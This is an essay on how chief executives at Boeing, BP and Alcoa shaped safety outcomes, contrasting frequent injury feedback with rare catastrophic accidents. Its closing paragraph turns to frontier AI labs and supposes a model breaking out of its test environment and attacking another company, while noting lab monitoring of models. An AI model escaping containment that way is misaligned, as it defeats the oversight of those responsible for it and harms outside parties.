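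Boeing's workers had struggled with its instructions for removing parts for a decade, under three chief executives, McNerney, Muilenburg and Calhoun. According to NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), Boeing substantially revised the instructions 11 times between 2013 and 2023. By 2023 they were more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than guidance on when the procedure applied.

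Boeing knew about the problem with these instructions. Employees filed 35 Speak Up reports about them between January 2019 and April 2024, and from 2020 to 2023 the company sent 12 alerts reminding staff of the rules or correcting common mistakes. In June 2023 it began a formal risk review of the instructions under its new safety management system. The review was still going on when workers left out the bolts three months later. Employees used the reporting channel, but managers kept responding with reminders. A chief executive who had asked every quarter which complaint came up most often might have prevented the accident.

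Investigators also found that the reforms had barely reached the factory. None of the production workers they interviewed could explain what a safety management system was, and most thought "safety culture" meant avoiding injuries at work. The interviews covered only a small part of the workforce. The NTSB had planned a broader survey for October 2024 but cancelled it after a seven-week strike stopped production, because the answers would no longer describe the factory as it was in September 2023.

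The expert panel reached similar conclusions from much more evidence. It conducted more than 250 interviews and seven surveys. Congress had ordered the review after the two crashes, and the panel started work in March 2023, ten months before the blowout, so its findings were not simply hindsight. ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* reported that Calhoun had urged "all teammates to use their voices to speak up", but the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else. Employees doubted that the company would protect people who reported problems. Managers could still use pay and layoff rankings to punish the staff who certified aircraft for the FAA. Boeing measured its safety training by how many people had completed it, without checking what they had learned.

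Calhoun can fairly blame some of this on the pandemic, when many experienced workers left. But the NTSB criticised Boeing for failing to manage that loss of experience, which was his management's responsibility.

### What the FAA imposed and what Kelly Ortberg changed

Calhoun announced in March 2024 that he would leave. Kelly Ortberg, an engineer who had run the avionics company Rockwell Collins, replaced him in August. By then the FAA had forced Boeing to make many of the changes that people now associate with Ortberg.

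| Change | Date | Chief executive | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board safety committee; engineers report to the chief engineer | 2019 | Muilenburg | Boeing's board |
| Halt to the expansion of 737 MAX production | January 2024 | Calhoun | FAA |
| Safety and quality plan | May 2024 | Calhoun | FAA ordered it, Boeing wrote it |
| Agreement to buy Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the fuselages | July 2024 | Calhoun | Boeing |
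| Gradual restart after the strike | Late 2024 | Ortberg | Boeing |
| Production limit raised from 38 to 42 a month | October 2025 | Ortberg | FAA |
| Increase to 47 a month | May 2026 | Ortberg | Boeing, with FAA approval |

According to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), in February 2024 the agency gave Calhoun 90 days to write a plan covering training, simpler instructions, suppliers and internal audits. It also put more inspectors in the factories and began weekly meetings between its senior officials and Boeing.

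The plan included six measures of quality that the FAA helped to refine. Two of them are rework, the hours that staff spend correcting faulty work on each aircraft, and "traveled work", the jobs still unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory. Boeing also stopped moving aircraft along the 737 line before workers had finished certain critical jobs, unless managers had assessed the risk and had a plan to reduce it. This rule addresses a cause of mistakes, since people who do a job late and out of order have to undo other people's work to reach it.

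Ortberg decided how seriously Boeing would follow the plan. After the strike, he restarted production over several weeks, and Mike Whitaker, then the FAA administrator, visited Boeing to see how the safety management system had guided the restart. Whitaker acknowledged progress but said Boeing still needed "a fundamental cultural shift".

The available measures have improved since then. In July 2026 Boeing (2026) reported 30% to 40% less rework on fuselages from Wichita, Kansas, since buying the site from Spirit. Calhoun had agreed to that purchase, and Boeing had tightened inspections at Spirit after the blowout, so Ortberg shares the credit. In May Ortberg described the company's indicators as "very positive" in Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026), but that is hard to judge without the numbers.

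A better test began on 29 September 2025, when Boeing and the FAA started issuing the certificates that declare each new aircraft safe to fly in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Shepardson (2026), in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*, reported that after eight months the FAA had found comparable quality in both sets of weeks, and that it restored Boeing's full authority in July 2026.

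Alternating weeks make a good comparison because the same factories built both groups of aircraft in the same months. The result suggests that Boeing's inspectors were about as strict as the government's. It doesn't show that the aircraft were better built than in 2023, because defects that both sets of inspectors missed would not affect the comparison.

By September 2026 Boeing was trying to build 47 MAX aircraft a month but could not do so steadily. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported that Ortberg blamed slow wing production. The company wants to reach 52 a month in 2027, which depends on a new assembly line at Everett, Washington. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported on 23 November that Boeing still had to pass an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from that line. Stephanie Pope, who runs the airliner business,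 told reporters in July that safety risk assessments help decide when to speed up production (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*). Her claim is plausible, but nobody can test it while a wing shortage and the FAA audit are holding the rate down anyway.

Crashes are an even poorer measure of Ortberg's record. An Air India 787 crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people, but Boeing had delivered that aircraft in 2014, before Ortberg became chief executive. A mistake that a worker makes at Boeing's Renton factory today may not cause trouble until someone else runs the company.

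On this evidence, the FAA deserves most of the credit for the content of Boeing's reforms, and Ortberg deserves some for carrying them out. For most of Calhoun's tenure, Boeing could make more money by building faster. Under the production limit, Ortberg had to satisfy the FAA about quality before he could increase output. The reforms will not be properly tested until the FAA relaxes its oversight, and as of August its inspectors were staying in the factories (FAA, 2026).

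### BP and the accidents that injury rates miss

Process safety means preventing rare, large accidents such as fires, explosions and toxic leaks. It depends on things like sound pipes, working alarms and correct pressure readings. Personal safety means preventing everyday injuries such as falls, cuts and burns, and depends more on handrails, gloves and careful lifting. A refinery can therefore halve its everyday injuries without improving its process safety.

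Preventing small accidents helps prevent large ones only when they have the same causes. That is a reasonable assumption for falls from ladders, where luck often determines whether someone gets a bruise or a broken neck. Many managers once assumed more generally that fewer small injuries meant a lower risk of disaster. In 1931 the insurance investigator Herbert Heinrich had claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody, all with much the same causes.

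The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 is the standard example. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed from a vent stack, and its vapour exploded. The blast injured about 180 people and killed 15, all of them in or near temporary office trailers that stood too close to the unit.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found in 2007 that the refinery's recorded injury rate the year before had been the lowest in its history, about a third of the industry average. Yet three workers had died in accidents there that year. The Board also found that BP had cut the refinery's budget while equipment was wearing out.

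A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker examined all five of BP's American refineries and reported in January 2007. It concluded that low injury rates had given BP "a false sense of confidence" about process safety. It also criticised the chief executive, John Browne, by name. Browne had made BP known for its attention to climate change, and the panel thought the refineries would probably have been safer if he had pushed process safety as hard. The panel could not test this expert judgment, but few official investigations have said so directly that a chief executive's priorities affected safety.

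### Tony Hayward's promise

Browne resigned in May 2007 after giving a court a false account of a personal relationship. He had already planned to leave that summer. Tony Hayward, who had run BP's exploration and production business, took over and promised to focus "like a laser" on safe and reliable operations.

Under Hayward, BP introduced a common operating management system in 2008, with rules for maintenance, risk and training, and said that most of its sites were using it by the end of 2009. Hayward also cut costs and thousands of jobs because BP's profits had fallen behind those of its rivals. BP's recorded injury rate dropped from 0.48 per 200,000 hours worked in 2007 to 0.34 in 2009, according to its annual reports.

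Process safety appeared not to have kept pace. In October 2009 OSHA proposed fining BP $87 million, mostly for failing to make repairs at Texas City that it had agreed to after the explosion. BP contested the fine and eventually paid about $64 million.

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed. Hours earlier, the crew had lowered the pressure in the well to test whether oil or gas would flow in. The pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch when it should have stayed at zero, but the crew and BP's supervisors accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on.

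A commission appointed by President Obama reported in January 2011 that the well was almost six weeks behind schedule and $58 million over budget. Many of the decisions that added to the risk also saved time. BP had recently reorganised its drilling engineers in the Gulf, and three days before the blowout the manager of the well team warned his boss that the operation could not succeed if they continued as they were. This gives some support to the view that reorganisation is itself hazardous.

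BP and Transocean executives were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. The Chemical Safety Board later found that the document meant to combine the two companies' safety rules covered six personal safety issues, such as when to wear a harness, but not blowouts. Five years after Texas City, BP was still confusing personal safety with the prevention of major accidents on one of its most dangerous operations.

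How much does the disaster count against Hayward? Suppose a company like BP has one disaster every ten years on average, and that disasters are independent. Hayward had been in charge for about three years. The chance of at least one disaster in that time is

1 − e^(−0.3) ≈ 26%.

If he had halved the risk, it would still have been

1 − e^(−0.15) ≈ 14%.

A disaster would be less than twice as likely if BP's new chief executive had changed nothing as if he had halved the risk, so the explosion alone is weak evidence that he failed. Three years without a disaster would have been even weaker evidence that he succeeded. The unfinished repairs and the missing rules on blowouts are stronger evidence, because investigators would have criticised them even if nobody had died.

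BP's next chief executive, Bob Dudley, created a central safety division whose staff could intervene at any site. BP was now counting the right events, its most serious leaks and other process safety failures, and reported 74 in 2011 and 20 in 2013. Part of that fall came from selling assets, including the Texas City refinery, and regulators were also watching BP closely.

### Paul O'Neill at Alcoa

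Alcoa's board made Paul O'Neill chief executive in 1987. He came from International Paper and had no experience of making aluminium. The board wanted him to revive a sluggish business, but making safety the priority was his own idea. At his first meeting with investors, he talked about injuries before profits. In *The Power of Habit* (2012), the journalist Charles Duhigg describes an investor who ran out to advise his clients to sell.

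O'Neill set a target of zero injuries, which many managers thought impossible. He then required business unit heads to report any injury to him within 24 hours, with a plan for preventing another. To meet that deadline, unit heads needed to hear from plant managers almost at once, and plant managers from supervisors. The rule therefore changed how people communicated several levels below O'Neill.

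O'Neill also told managers to fix hazards immediately instead of waiting for next year's safety budget, and gave workers his home phone number in case their managers refused. Six months after he arrived, a young worker in Arizona died trying to clear a jammed machine. O'Neill called the senior managers together and told them that all of them, himself included, had killed the man. Within days, Alcoa repainted guardrails and rewrote procedures at its plants.

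O'Neill applied the rule against hiding injuries to successful executives too. In 1996 a Benedictine nun complained at a shareholders' meeting about conditions at Alcoa's plants in Mexico. O'Neill sent people to investigate, and they learned that fumes had made workers ill. Local managers had fixed the problem, but the executive in charge had never told headquarters. O'Neill dismissed him, although his division had grown rapidly. After that, managers knew they could be punished more severely for hiding an injury than for the injury itself.

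Most accounts use company figures showing that Alcoa's lost-workday rate fell 89%, from 1.86 per 100 workers when O'Neill arrived to about 0.2 when he left in 2000. These figures must count injuries that caused at least one missed workday, though they are often described as days lost, because American employers lost about 70 days per 100 workers in 1987.

Other American companies improved too, but by much less. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the rate of all recorded injuries and illnesses in manufacturing fell by about a quarter, from 11.9 per 100 full-time workers in 1987 to 9.0 in 2000. The rate of injuries that led to days away from work, a measure closer to Alcoa's, fell across private industry from 3.0 in 1992 to 1.8 in 2000. The same proportional fall would have taken Alcoa's rate from 1.86 to about 1.1.

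Employers can cut this rate without preventing injuries by giving hurt workers desk jobs instead of sending them home, and more employers did so in the 1990s. Alcoa may have done some of this, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 1.1 and 0.2, especially since the company punished concealment. Regression to the mean is also an unlikely explanation, because Alcoa's injury rate was already below average when O'Neill arrived.

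The bigger problem is that Alcoa became famous because management writers were looking for a chief executive who had transformed safety. One who used the same methods with ordinary results would not have been given a chapter in a bestseller. Alcoa is therefore good evidence that a new leader can greatly reduce injuries, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Why O'Neill succeeded where Calhoun and Hayward struggled

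| | Calhoun at Boeing | Hayward at BP | O'Neill at Alcoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Get the MAX flying again and restore trust | Improve operations and catch up with rivals | Revive the business, with safety as his own priority |
| Time as chief executive | 4 years 7 months | 3 years 5 months | 12 years |
| Change below the top | New committees and training, little understood in the factory | New management system, with gaps on a contractor's rig | Injury reports from every plant within 24 hours |
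| Feedback | Frequent on defects, rare on accidents | Frequent on injuries, rare on explosions | Frequent |

Time in office is the least convincing explanation for the difference. O'Neill had 12 years and Calhoun had only four before the blowout, but four should have been enough to rewrite one set of instructions that staff kept complaining about. Lack of time is a better excuse for Hayward, because replacing equipment and retraining people across a company of BP's size takes years.

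All three chief executives had to make money as well as improve safety. Hayward was cutting costs at BP while he promised safer operations, and extra checks at Macondo cost the company about $1 million in rig time for each day they took. Calhoun needed to deliver aircraft to pay off Boeing's debts from the grounding and the pandemic. O'Neill also had to satisfy Alcoa's shareholders, but much of what prevents injuries in a smelter, such as tidy work and reliable machines, also makes production cheaper.

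O'Neill's greatest advantage was probably that the injuries he wanted to prevent were frequent. At a rate of 1.86 lost-time injuries per 100 workers, a company with 50,000 workers has about 930 a year, or 18 a week. A chief executive can therefore tell within months whether a new measure works, and managers get constant practice at responding. Hayward would have learned nothing about the cement in a well from injury reports, even if he had received every one within 24 hours.

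But rare accidents usually follow more common warning signs. BP could have counted leaks, failed alarms and overdue inspections, and the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for doing so in the month of the Macondo blowout. Boeing had written warnings in those 35 Speak Up reports. A chief executive who demanded to hear about such events as quickly as O'Neill heard about injuries could have learned from them every week.

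Frontier AI labs face both common and rare hazards. Chatbots give harmful answers often enough for a lab to measure whether a new safeguard helps, but a model rarely breaks out of its test environment and attacks another company. A new chief executive could therefore get ChatGPT or Gemini to give noticeably fewer harmful answers while the risk of a much larger accident grew. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models collects the right kind of warning sign, but people at Boeing also collected warning signs and responded by sending out another reminder.
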